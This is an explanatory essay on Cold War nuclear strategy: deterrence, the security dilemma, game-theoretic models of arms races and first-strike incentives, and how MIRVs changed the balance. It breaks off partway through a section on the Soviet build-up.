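# Weapons That Left Rival States Less Secure, and Agreements to Forgo Them

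## What does it mean for a state to be secure against nuclear attack?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each acquired weapons that increased its own military power but left both countries more exposed to war. Two prominent examples were MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles) and anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems. MIRVs allow one missile to carry several warheads and send each to its own target. ABM systems use interceptors, launchers and radars to destroy incoming long-range missiles. In 1972 the two governments agreed to give up almost all missile defense, but they did not restrict MIRVs.

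Since the 1950s, the nuclear powers have protected themselves mainly by making their rivals fear retaliation. When each side's safety depends on the other's fear, more warheads and better shields can make a country less safe, though in most earlier wars similar measures would have made it safer.

### Deterrence and the second strike

No country has ever had a reliable way to stop a large nuclear attack already under way, so governments rely on deterrence. They threaten retaliation that would make an attacker lose more than it could gain. The threat works only if enough weapons would survive the attack to carry it out. A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. Strategists use the term counterforce for targeting an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. A state has second-strike capability if it can absorb a first strike and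 still retaliate with unacceptable damage.

The number of weapons a state has is a poor guide to whether it is secure against nuclear attack. The journalist Richard Rovere claimed that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter even an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a think tank close to the US Air Force, replied in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that the ten bombers would almost certainly never take off. Even at ten separate bases, in very strong shelters, he argued, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack on it.

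He listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear. It must run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defenses there, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. If 80% of the weapons that reached each of the five wartime hurdles cleared it, only about a third of the force would destroy its targets (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The attacker can also choose which hurdle to make harder.

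*The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a university course page, distinguishes the damage a state could do by striking first (D1) from the damage it could do after absorbing a first strike (D2). D2 is presumably always smaller, and deterrence of a first strike depends on D2. The page dates the start of mutual deterrence, with a secure second strike on both sides, to 1968, more than twenty years into the nuclear age.

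### Silos, bombers and submarines

The United States and Russia both keep nuclear weapons on land-based missiles, bombers and submarines, some of which would survive an attack much better than others.

Bombers are the easiest to destroy, because they sit in the open at a small number of known airfields. Wohlstetter found in the congressional record that American bombers flew an average of 31 hours a month each, about 4 percent of the time, though many people in the 1950s believed that a third of the force was in the air at any moment. Spreading the bombers over more bases helped only up to a point, since one more base cost far more than the one extra Soviet weapon needed to hit it. In a crisis, though, crews can disperse the bombers and take off, and commanders can call them back if the crisis passes (Congressional Research Service, 2021). This requires warning, and the United States has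 not kept its bombers on daily alert since 1991.

Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), land-based missiles that can reach another continent, mostly sit in underground silos of concrete and steel. According to the Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent*, such silos can survive anything short of multiple strikes by high-yield warheads. But a silo cannot move, and the enemy knows where it is. If an attack seems to be coming, a president has perhaps half an hour to decide whether to launch the missiles or risk losing them, and nobody can recall a missile after launch.

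Submarines survive by hiding. The Obama administration's 2010 review of nuclear policy called them the most survivable part of the American force, and that judgment is not very controversial. They have more trouble with another requirement on Wohlstetter's list, communication, because a message has to reach a boat deep under water. Their survival also depends on nobody finding a good way to track them.

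### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Crisis stability means that neither side would gain by striking first in a crisis. Suppose two rivals keep all their bombers on a few open airfields. Each could wipe out the other's force by attacking and would lose its own if the other attacked first, so a false alarm could start a war that neither government wanted. If they put their weapons on submarines at sea instead, neither gains by attacking and both can safely wait. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), thought the 1950s had been uncomfortably close to the airfield case. He added that the decade would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood their position, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first.

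Arms-race stability means that neither side has a strong reason to enlarge or change its forces in response to the other. For example, if Moscow doubled the number of missiles it kept at sea, American submarines would be as hard to find as before, so Washington would have no military need to build more.

Much depends on how much it costs one side to offset the other's new arms. Suppose each side must spend k dollars to offset every dollar the other spends. If k is 0.5, a dollar of new arms leads the rival to spend 50 cents, the first side then spends 25 cents, and total spending levels off at about two dollars. If k is 1.5, each response is larger than the last and nothing brings the race to an end. Jervis made this argument in words, and an American study in the 1960s gave it some practical support. Glenn Kent, then an Air Force brigadier general, spent most of a year studying every available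 means of limiting the damage from a Soviet attack, from interceptors to fallout shelters. According to Kent's memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, his main conclusion was that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such investment with a larger attack, at less expense. US policy then shifted toward making the second strike secure.

Two rivals can have arms race stability without crisis stability. If both obeyed a treaty that froze the number of missiles on each side, they would not race to build more. But if those missiles were vulnerable to attack, both governments would still be tempted to strike first in a crisis.

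### The security dilemma

In the usual modern sense, a security dilemma is a situation in which steps one state takes to make itself safer make another state less safe, even if neither wants to attack. Herz, who named the problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), began with groups that live side by side under no common authority. Each has reason to fear attack, so each gathers power. That makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst. Since none can ever feel entirely safe, "the vicious circle of security and power accumulation is on."

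Jervis compared this with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without threatening anyone else. States seldom have such measures. Britain before the First World War needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy able to do that could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies, whatever the British intended. A government gains little by explaining its good intentions, because it cannot bind its successors, and a careful rival plans for what they could do with the same ships.

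Scholars disagree about how much of the Cold War the security dilemma explains. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, pointed out that it applies only if both sides would have settled for what they had, and that behavior alone rarely shows whether they would. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to press the Americans over West Berlin. That looks aggressive, but he seems to have cared about West Berlin largely because he wanted to shore up East Germany and keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, which suggests he was also afraid. Jervis also allowed for a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in return for safety but no available arrangement can make them safe.

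If one state arms and its rival arms in reply, the first state loses its new advantage. Glaser observed in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) that this does not explain why the first state should end up less safe than before it armed. For that to happen, something else has to go wrong. The new weapons may give an advantage to whichever side shoots first, for instance, or the buildup may convince the rival that it faces an aggressor.

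### Jervis's four situations

Jervis's 1978 article is best known for working out when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild. He used two variables.

A state's security depends partly on whether offense or defense has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land or to hold one's own. Leaders' beliefs about this can matter as much as the truth. In 1914 European governments acted on the belief that whoever moved first would gain an insurmountable lead. The fighting then showed that defense, with trenches and machine guns, was far stronger.

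The other variable is whether offensive weapons and postures look different from defensive ones. If they do, a peaceful state can arm without frightening its neighbors, and an aggressor reveals itself by the weapons it buys. Forts are clearly defensive because they cannot be used to invade. Many weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them to protect its troops on the battlefield. Jervis accepted that there is no sharp line but still thought that many weapons are clearly offensive or clearly defensive.

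Putting the two variables together gives four situations, and Jervis described a nuclear version of each:

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offense and defense look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Arms races are likely, and crises turn into wars. Nuclear version: both sides rely on vulnerable weapons aimed at each other's weapons. | A security dilemma exists, but both sides may still find enough security. Nuclear version: both rely on well-protected, single-warhead ICBMs and think limited nuclear war impossible. |
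| **Offense and defense look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states get some warning. Nuclear version: both rely on submarines, and both are good at hunting them. | Doubly stable. Nuclear version: both rely on submarines that neither can find, and neither takes limited nuclear strikes seriously. |

Jervis thought that most of history resembled the case in which defense has the advantage but offensive and defensive postures look alike. Technology can change that. An attacker with single-warhead missiles has to use more than one of them to destroy each silo, so it uses up more missiles than it destroys. Jervis warned that if both sides came to rely on ICBMs with several independently targeted warheads (MIRVs), they could recreate the doubly dangerous case, in which offense has the advantage and the postures look alike.

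### Why protecting cities can be a threat

Nobody can defend against nuclear weapons, but Jervis argued that deterrence produces much the same results as a defensive advantage. Both sides can have second-strike capability at once, protecting it costs less than threatening it, and neither has a reason to strike first. He also thought deterrence was cheap, estimating that deterring a direct attack took less than 1 percent of American national product. That still looks about right. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an official estimate of $946 billion over ten years for operating and modernizing US nuclear forces, or roughly 0.3 percent of the economy each year.

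Security that depends on retaliation reverses the ordinary meaning of offense and defense. A missile that can hit a city but is too inaccurate to hit a silo can neither disarm the enemy nor shield its owner's population. Its owner would be mad to use it over a border dispute, since the enemy would destroy the owner's cities in return. The owner can credibly threaten to use it only in retaliation for an attack on itself or its closest allies, so the enemy has little to fear from it unless it attacks them.

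If the owner also acquires a working defense for its cities, or warheads accurate enough to destroy the enemy's missiles on the ground, it could start a war and expect to survive the retaliation. The enemy has lost its second-strike capability, or fears that it soon will, and must build more weapons or consider using its existing ones early. As Jervis put it, "In the context of deterrence, offensive weapons are those that provide defense." This was one reason some supporters of arms control in the 1970s opposed ABM systems around cities but accepted them around missile fields.

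Wohlstetter had seen part of the problem earlier. He thought it prudent for a state to be able to blunt a badly planned attack, but he conceded in *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) that this ability might suggest an intent to strike first, unless the state also had a very strong second-strike capability and so no need to hurry.

Jervis took two objections seriously. The first is that allies and enemies may read the number of warheads as a sign of resolve, whatever its military use. The second is that a nuclear war might be limited, with each side destroying the other's forces a few at a time, in which case numbers would matter a great deal. He replied that both objections depend on what leaders believe, and that the United States could weaken them by saying consistently that no nuclear war would stay limited. This seems a little hopeful, because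 the other side would have to be persuaded, and Jervis himself saw some evidence that Soviet leaders were not content with deterrence alone.

American behavior did not fit the theory very well either. The Congressional Research Service (2022) reports that US strategic forces peaked in the late 1980s at around 14,000 warheads, far more than retaliation against cities could require. Jervis had noted that a state might build very large forces either as insurance or to attack the other side's missiles, so rivals had trouble inferring each other's intentions from them. One of his examples is now out of date. In 1978 submarine missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets. The American Trident II, in service since 1990, is well suited to surviving a first strike but can also destroy silos, so it could be used in a first strike too.

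### Timeline

- **August 1957:** The Soviet Union tested the R-7, the first ICBM.
- **November 1960:** The USS *George Washington* began the first American patrol with submarine-launched ballistic missiles.
- **1970:** The US Air Force brought Minuteman III into service. It was the first Minuteman missile to carry multiple warheads, as the Congressional Research Service (2022) records.
- **May 1972:** The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, along with an interim agreement that capped their offensive missile launchers.
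- **July 1991:** The two countries signed START I, the first treaty to reduce their long-range nuclear forces.
- **June 2002:** The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty.
- **April 2010:** The United States and Russia signed New START, which limited deployed strategic warheads and the missiles and bombers that carry them.
- **February 5, 2026:** New START expired. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reported that Washington had not answered a Russian offer to keep observing its central limits informally. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, had warned a month earlier that expiry would leave the two countries' deployed strategic weapons without any limit for the first time since 1972.

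## How can a new weapons option leave both rivals worse off?

A new weapon creates three possible situations for two rivals: neither has it, only one has it, or both have it. The weapon leaves both worse off if each would rather neither had it than both had it. Each state ranks the situations for itself, and its ranking should count everything it cares about, including the money it spends, the chance of war and the damage a war would do.

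Governments sometimes overlook the possibility that neither side builds. In 1903 a British army memo considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Britain and Russia were rivals. If only Britain built one, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia did, it would gain a considerable offensive one. If both did, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The memo favored building. Jervis, who quoted it, noticed that it never mentioned the possibility of neither side building. The memo compared two railways only with a Russian railway and no British one, though by its own account two railways would leave Britain poorer and no safer than none.

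Some weapons leave both rivals better off. If each side can hide its missile submarines, for example, each may feel safer when both have them than when neither does. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts even argued that the United States and the Soviet Union would both gain if the Soviets protected their missiles better.

How each rival would fare if only one of them had the weapon affects whether they can avoid building it, but not whether it leaves both worse off once both have it.

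### A game with numbers

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to build a new weapon. The table lists A's payoff first, then B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to hold back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If A expects B to build, A gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. So A does better by building, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both build and get 2 each, although each would have gotten 3 if neither had built.

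Neither state can fix this alone. If A scraps its weapon and B keeps its own, A falls from 2 to 1 and B rises to 4. They need mutual restraint, in which each gives up the option on condition that the other does too. Jervis pointed out that each state in this position would willingly give up the power to build if its rival also lost it, but otherwise has good reason to keep it.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which police question two prisoners separately and each is tempted to accuse the other. The political scientist James Fearon notes that the dilemma became a common model of arms races after the Second World War. An older model, by Lewis Richardson, used equations in which states reacted to each other automatically rather than by choice.

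Theorists usually represent an arms control agreement as the same game played many times. Suppose A and B choose again every year, each can see what the other did, and A values next year's payoff at a fraction d of this year's. If both always hold back, A's payoffs are worth 3/(1 − d). If A builds, it gets 4 this year and, once B has built in reply, 2 every year after that, which is worth 4 + 2d/(1 − d). Holding back is at least as good when d is ½ or more. So a reasonably patient state can hold back without trusting its rival's good intentions, provided that each would notice if the other cheated. Jervis added that breaking a large bargain into small steps helps, because neither side then loses much if the other cheats on one of them.

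A lot depends on how bad it is to be the only one without the weapon. Jervis thought fear of this drives the security dilemma more than anything else. When American officials argued over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, its opponents believed the US margin of safety was large enough that the country would be in no danger even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Its supporters thought a Soviet lead would mean almost certain catastrophe. Unless a state can safely be behind for a while, it can't wait to see what its rival does and has to build the weapon on the mere suspicion that its rival will.

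### When assurance is enough, and when no deal exists

With slightly different payoffs, the same two choices pose quite different problems. The table below gives A's payoffs only.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | A prefers a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Only A builds | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Both build | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Only B builds | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau. Hunters will all eat well if they trap a stag together, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, so nobody is tempted to cheat. A hunter leaves his post only if he thinks somebody else is about to leave.

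In an arms rivalry of this kind, A would build only out of fear that B will. If A thinks B will build with probability q, A gets 4 − 3q on average by holding back and 3 − q by building, so it holds back as long as q is below ½. B only has to convince A that B probably won't build, without accepting a penalty or giving anything up. That can still be difficult, because suspicion spreads. Jervis observed that a hunter who voices doubts about the others gives them a reason to doubt him, making them more likely to leave the hunt.

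Now suppose A has the payoffs in the last column and B has those of the prisoner's dilemma. A might be richer or technically ahead and expect to end up ahead in an arms race. A ban would lower A's payoff from 3 to 2, so however good the inspection is, A will accept a ban only if B also offers something else that A wants.

Lichbach (1990), in *When Is an Arms Rivalry a Prisoner's Dilemma?*, considered four games that might describe an arms rivalry: the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, Chicken, and Deadlock, in which both states prefer a race. In Chicken, the worst outcome for each state is that both build, so each tries to convince the other that it will build no matter what and that the other should give way.

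It is often unclear which game two real states are playing. Amadae (2015), in *Deterrence*, argued that Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, began by assuming that both superpowers wanted to coexist, which suggests a stag hunt. She argued that he then chose the prisoner's dilemma because the stakes were so high and each side was so unsure of the other's intentions. She thinks this choice was harmful because it meant treating a state that wanted only to be safe as if it most wanted to exploit its rival, and because it made pursuing superiority look logical. In her view, the superpowers were no longer in a prisoner's dilemma by the time of the first arms limitation agreements, because both had forces that could survive a first strike.

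Her criticism seems only partly fair. In Schelling's own analysis of surprise attack, peace is initially the best outcome for both sides. The situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma only when each side thinks the other is likely enough to attack.

### Why a weapon can make striking first more tempting

Weapons also change what a government might do in a crisis. Suppose a state expects damage F from a war that it starts and damage S if its rival strikes first, and it estimates that the rival will strike with probability p. If the state waits, its expected damage is pS, so striking first looks better when F is less than pS, which means p is greater than F/S. Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, called the threshold F/S the "critical risk" (Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*).

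Suppose F is 90 and S is 100. The threshold is 0.9, so the government would prefer to strike only if it were more than 90 percent sure of an attack. Then it acquires a weapon that can destroy much of the rival's force on the ground, and F falls to 40, which lowers the threshold to 0.4. If the government thinks there is a 45 percent chance of an attack, it now does better to strike, even though it would much prefer peace to a war in which it loses 40.

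If the rival gets the same weapon, its threshold also falls to 0.4, and each side knows this about the other. Each now has to allow for a rival that would attack on weaker evidence, so its estimate of p should go up, which brings both states closer to the lowered threshold.

In *Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a chapter he first wrote in 1958, Schelling (1980) reached a more general version of the rule by comparing two mistakes. A state can attack a rival that would have stayed at peace, or it can wait when its rival was going to attack. In the example above, before the new weapon arrives, a state loses 90 by making the first mistake and 10 by making the second. Afterward, the losses are 40 and 60.

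Schelling asked whether two rivals could keep making each other more afraid, each fearing attack because the other does. In his model, each side has a known probability of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or accident. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. If the probability is 0.2 on each side, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. If it is 0.8 on each side, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The threshold between these outcomes is 0.5. If only one side's probability is above it, the other side attacks in self-defense, and the first side, knowing this, attacks too.

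So between two calculating players who knew these probabilities, fear made no difference below the limit and made war certain above it, rather than building up gradually.

Fear can build gradually if the two sides rely on imperfect warning systems. A radar crew may miss a bomber or mistake a seagull for one, and with a given system, guarding against one error makes the other more likely. A more worried government will tell its crews to act on less evidence. That makes an accidental attack more likely, so the rival has more to fear and does the same. Both would be safer if they agreed to wait for better evidence, but neither can easily see what instructions the other has given.

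Schelling concluded that a state can gain by visibly reducing its own ability to attack by surprise, or by paying to improve its rival's warning system. He compared the rivals to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it, because otherwise they cannot do business.

Ellsberg applied the threshold to a proposal the United States was considering, to place intermediate-range missiles at fixed, lightly protected sites in Europe. The Soviet Union could destroy such missiles without warning, so Ellsberg thought they would add little to its losses if it attacked, contrary to the usual argument for them. But they would be very useful to the United States if it struck first, so they would raise S for the Soviet Union and lower F for the United States, which would lower both countries' thresholds. For example,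 if the Soviet F stayed at 60 while S rose from 80 to 120, the Soviet threshold would fall from 0.75 to 0.5.

Submarines, protected silos and mobile missiles have the opposite effect if they do little to improve their owner's first strike. They make retaliation more certain, which raises the rival's F toward its S. When F equals S, the threshold is 1, and the rival gains nothing by striking first even if it is certain that an attack is coming.

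### What the threshold assumes

The formula assumes that one decision-maker compares average damage on a single scale. Real leaders may refuse to start a nuclear war whatever the averages are, or they may distrust their generals' estimate of F, which nobody has tested. Leaders may also act on impulse, and a subordinate may act without orders. Ellsberg listed both among the reasons an attack might come even when the calculation favored waiting.

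It also assumes that a state suffers no damage if peace holds. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, noted that early writers on arms control left out what states expected to happen without a war. If a government expects to suffer damage D in that case, perhaps because it is losing an ally or facing an uprising, the threshold becomes (F − D)/(S − D). With F at 40, S at 100 and D at 20, the threshold drops from 0.4 to 0.25, so the same weapon is more dangerous in the hands of a government that expects to suffer even if war does not come.

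Finally, the state in the model can only launch an all-out strike or wait. In practice it might disperse its bombers, or launch its missiles once it detects an attack. Launching on warning reduces S, which raises the threshold, but a false alarm could then start the war.

Despite these simplifications, the formula is useful for comparing weapons. It cannot give the probability of war in any particular crisis, and Ellsberg did not think it could. He called his framework at most "a machine for asking useful questions".

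### Three routes to mutual harm

Rivals can end up with "both" ranked below "neither" in three ways.

The mildest harm is wasted money. Both states pay for the weapon, the advantages cancel out, and neither is more likely to be attacked than before. The two railways to Seistan would have been an example. A ban in such cases would save money without doing much for peace.

A weapon can also increase the temptation to strike first, even if it costs nothing and the two forces stay exactly equal. If both sides' F falls from 90 to 40, the military balance between them looks unchanged, but a false alarm is much more dangerous. An agreement that only keeps the numbers equal does not reduce that danger.

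The remaining route is a provoked counter-deployment, in which the rival answers with weapons it would not otherwise have built. This can leave the first state facing a larger threat than before. Suppose A and B have 100 missiles each, and A buys a system that B's planners think could destroy half of B's missiles before launch. B wants to be sure that 100 will survive, so it builds another 100. If A's system turns out to destroy only a quarter of them, A faces 150 missiles where it used to face 100. Even if B is not hostile, it may respond this way out of caution about a system it cannot test. This is one answer to Glaser's puzzle about why a state should end up less safe after arming.

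One weapon can do harm by all three routes, but governments tend to notice the money. Jervis argued that leaders who do not understand the security dilemma think the expense is the only drawback of building up their arms. When in doubt, they "play it safe" and buy more, and they overestimate how much safety more arms can bring.

### What if the rival is an aggressor?

The discussion so far has assumed that both states mostly want to be safe. If one wants to conquer the other, a new weapon may not seem to trap them both. The aggressor wants an advantage and the victim wants to deny it one, which looks like an ordinary conflict of interest. The political scientist Randall Schweller has argued that there is no security dilemma when such an aggressor exists.

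Jervis described the disagreement as one between two models of how wars start. In the spiral model, the security dilemma increases hostility until two states fight a war that neither needed. In the deterrence model, war starts because a state failed to threaten an aggressor strongly enough. Many people think the spiral model fits 1914 and the deterrence model fits 1939, although Jervis thought the history of 1914 was ambiguous. The policies that follow from the two models often contradict each other, because reassurance can calm a frightened rival but encourage an aggressive one.

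Either model can mislead a government. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the new NATO treaty, and Senator Tom Connally compared it to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. A government that reasons this way will take every objection to its arms as proof of bad intentions. British leaders in the 1930s made the opposite mistake. They treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom they could satisfy, partly because of what they believed about the causes of the First World War.

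Whether the aggressor changes the problem depends on how it ranks the three worlds. A state can want its neighbor's territory and still prefer that neither side has a weapon that makes accidental nuclear war more likely. The formula p > F/S doesn't require either side to be peaceful, and Jervis accepted that fear of surprise attack could lead two states into an unwanted war even if one of them was highly aggressive. Enemies have shared such interests before. Throughout the Second World War, despite their extreme hostility, the two sides refrained from using poison gas against each other.

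But aggression does make restraint harder. An aggressor may gain much more from being the only one with the weapon. If that payoff rises from 4 to 6 in the repeated game above, the aggressor will hold back only if it values next year's payoff at ¾ or more of this year's, up from ½. Glaser argued in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that the rival's preferences can change too. Two states that want only security would be in a stag hunt. But if one of them instead faces a "greedy" state, which wants to expand for reasons other than security, it may be in a prisoner's dilemma, because it becomes safer by weakening the greedy state now. And if the aggressor expects to win a race, it prefers both states having the weapon to neither having it, so no deal to forgo the weapon is possible.

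It is also debatable whether to make an aggressor's weapons safer. Some American strategists feared that if neither superpower could gain from a nuclear first strike, the Soviet Union could threaten Western Europe without much risk, because a US threat to respond with all-out war would not be believable. Jervis replied that smaller conflicts can get out of control whatever the leaders intend. During the Cuban missile crisis, a local Soviet officer had an American U-2 spy plane shot down against Moscow's wishes. This danger could deter an attack on an ally even if both sides' nuclear forces were secure. I find this only partly reassuring, since it relies on the possibility of disaster to keep the peace.

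Governments usually have to decide without knowing whether their rival is frightened or greedy. Glaser pointed out that it is a logical mistake to assume the worst whenever a rival arms. If a frightened state and a greedy one would both have bought the same weapon, the purchase gives the other side no reason to change its opinion of the rival. A rival's willingness to accept a limit can be more informative, especially if the limit would hurt a greedy state more than a frightened one.

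## Did putting several warheads on one missile make both superpowers less safe?

Between 1970 and the mid-1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union added thousands of nuclear warheads, mostly by putting more on each missile. Many arms control specialists think this left both countries worse off. Some scholars think the United States gained from it. Soviet records also show that the missiles Americans feared most were less accurate than they had believed.

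### How one missile reaches several targets

The main rocket of a MIRVed missile burns for a few minutes and then drops away, leaving a small maneuvering platform, the "bus", coasting through space. The bus uses its own guidance system and small motors to steer onto a path to the first target, releases a warhead, then shifts to a slightly different path and releases the next. The warheads fall unpowered over such a long distance that a change of a few meters per second in their velocity at release moves the point of impact by kilometers. A bus can usually reach targets up to a few hundred kilometers apart.

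Some earlier missiles scattered several warheads without aiming them separately. The American submarine-launched Polaris A-3 carried three from 1964, and the Soviet Union later built similar missiles. In *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (2016), edited by Krepon, Wheeler and Mason, the Russian specialists Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin explain that Soviet crews could aim only the middle warhead of such a group with any precision. The others flew so close to it that the first explosion might destroy them. Such a missile could devastate a city but was of little use against a field of missile silos.

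The drawback of carrying several warheads is that the bus adds weight and each warhead has to be smaller. The Minuteman III had three warheads of 170 kilotons each (a kiloton is the explosive force of 1,000 tons of TNT), while earlier Minutemen carried a single warhead of about 1,200 kilotons.

### Why accuracy matters

Engineers measure a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aim point inside which half the warheads will land. The lethal radius is the distance within which an explosion destroys the target, and it depends on the warhead's power and the strength of the silo. If misses scatter around the aim point in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance of missing by more than a distance r is 0.5^((r/CEP)²). One warhead therefore destroys a silo with probability

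P = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius/CEP)²)

The chance is 50 percent if the lethal radius equals the CEP, 16 percent if it is half the CEP, and 94 percent if it is twice the CEP.

The lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the warhead's power, so doubling the radius takes a warhead eight times as powerful. Halving the CEP raises P by the same amount with no extra power. Better accuracy could therefore let small warheads threaten silos. In 1970 Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, thought an accuracy of 0.1 mile was feasible for the Minuteman III and would give each warhead a 90 percent chance of destroying a Soviet silo. By the formula, the same warhead with a CEP of 0.2 mile would have had a 44 percent chance.

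### A worked exchange

Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and no other nuclear weapons, and each warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying the silo it targets. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all its missiles, one at each silo, destroys 800 missiles and has none left, while its victim still has 200. If the attacker fired fewer, it would still use up more missiles than it destroyed.

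If each side has 1,000 missiles with ten warheads apiece, an attacker needs only 200 missiles to aim two warheads at every enemy silo, or 2,000 in all. Both warheads fail to destroy a silo with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, so the attack destroys 960 silos. The victim has 40 missiles left, and the attacker has 800.

| Warheads on each missile | Missiles the attacker fires | Warheads aimed at each silo | Attacker's missiles left | Victim's missiles left |
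|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 667 | 2 | 333 | 40 |
| 10 | 200 | 2 | 800 | 40 |

An attacker that aims two warheads at each silo destroys more missiles than it fires if each of its missiles carries more than about 2.1 warheads. Three warheads per missile are therefore enough to give the attacker the advantage.

The two forces are equal before the attack in every row, so equal numbers do not remove the danger. Henry Kissinger, who helped shape American nuclear policy in the 1970s as national security adviser and secretary of state, argued in *A New Approach to Arms Control*, an essay for Time, that multiple warheads would bring back the attacker's advantage even if both sides had the same number of missiles and warheads. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* (2010) gives two reasons. Extra warheads make a missile more useful for attacking silos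 and also a more valuable target, since two incoming warheads can destroy a missile carrying ten.

Although only 40 of the victim's missiles survive, they carry 400 warheads, twice as many as the 200 single-warhead missiles that survive in the table's first row. So a government that wants only to retaliate also has a reason to want MIRVs.

Four hundred warheads could ruin any country, so a calm leader would gain little by attacking. In terms of Ellsberg's threshold, F is still close to S. But a leader already convinced that war is coming might see a great difference between being hit by 400 warheads and by several thousand.

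### What the example leaves out

Some of the attacker's missiles would fail. Suppose one in five does. If the attacker aims two warheads from the same missile at each silo, about 232 of the victim's missiles survive, because a single missile failure spares the silo both warheads. If the two warheads come from different missiles, about 130 survive. American planners used the second method, called cross-targeting, in the 1970s.

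The blast and debris from the first warhead's explosion may also destroy the next warhead on its way in, an effect known as fratricide, so an attack with two warheads per silo needs very careful timing.

The victim might also launch its missiles on warning, leaving the attacker to blow up empty silos.

Most importantly, neither superpower kept all its weapons in silos. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, quotes a 1980 US intelligence estimate that American forces could destroy more than 70 percent of Soviet economic value even without most of their ICBMs. An attacker also had to trust accuracy figures never tested in war. Soviet missiles flew about 6,300 kilometers in the relevant tests, but American missile fields were 8,000 to 9,000 kilometers away.

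### The American build-up

American officials approved MIRVs for submarine missiles in 1965 and for the Minuteman III in early 1966. They wanted to be able to overwhelm Soviet missile defenses. They also wanted to add warheads without building more missiles.

Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, two American political scientists, describe resistance within the armed services in another chapter of Krepon and colleagues' book. Strategic Air Command disliked trading one powerful warhead for several weaker ones, and the Air Force saw that MIRVs would weaken its case for a larger Minuteman force. Civilians in the Pentagon had to push for the program and agreed to pay for a multi-megaton warhead that the Air Force wanted. The Navy's missile office resisted making its new Poseidon missile accurate enough to attack silos, partly to avoid another fight with the Air Force over how to divide nuclear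 missions.

The United States first tested a MIRV system in 1968. In June 1970 the first ten Minuteman IIIs became operational in North Dakota, and in March 1971 the submarine *James Madison* went on patrol with 16 Poseidons, each able to carry ten or more warheads. By June 1975 the Air Force had finished deploying 550 Minuteman IIIs. Arbatov and Dvorkin calculate that MIRVs added about 5,000 warheads between 1970 and 1978, which doubled the American strategic total to almost 10,000.

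Planners found targets for the additional warheads. The American target list grew from about 10,000 sites in 1967 to 16,000 in 1971, 25,000 by the mid-1970s and 40,000 in 1978. It is hard to believe that national security required so many. The political scientist Ronald Tammen, whom Arbatov and Dvorkin quote, found that during the early expansion planners added relatively insignificant targets and assigned several warheads to the more important ones.

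The first American MIRVs were not especially good at destroying silos. In the late 1970s, a new guidance system doubled the accuracy of the Minuteman III. The Air Force also gave 300 of these missiles 330-kiloton warheads, nearly twice as powerful as the old ones. If an original warhead had a 20 percent chance of destroying a particular silo, the formula gives the improved version a chance of about 75 percent. The number of warheads had not changed, so a treaty that counted only missiles or warheads would not have restricted this improvement.

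### The Soviet build-up

In the late 1960s Soviet officials argued so bitterly over nuclear strategy that the dispute became known as the "small civil war." They could keep the vulnerable missiles they had built that decade, which were really only suitable for striking first, or build a force that could survive an attack and retaliate. They chose to build new missiles with several warheads each and put them in stronger silos.

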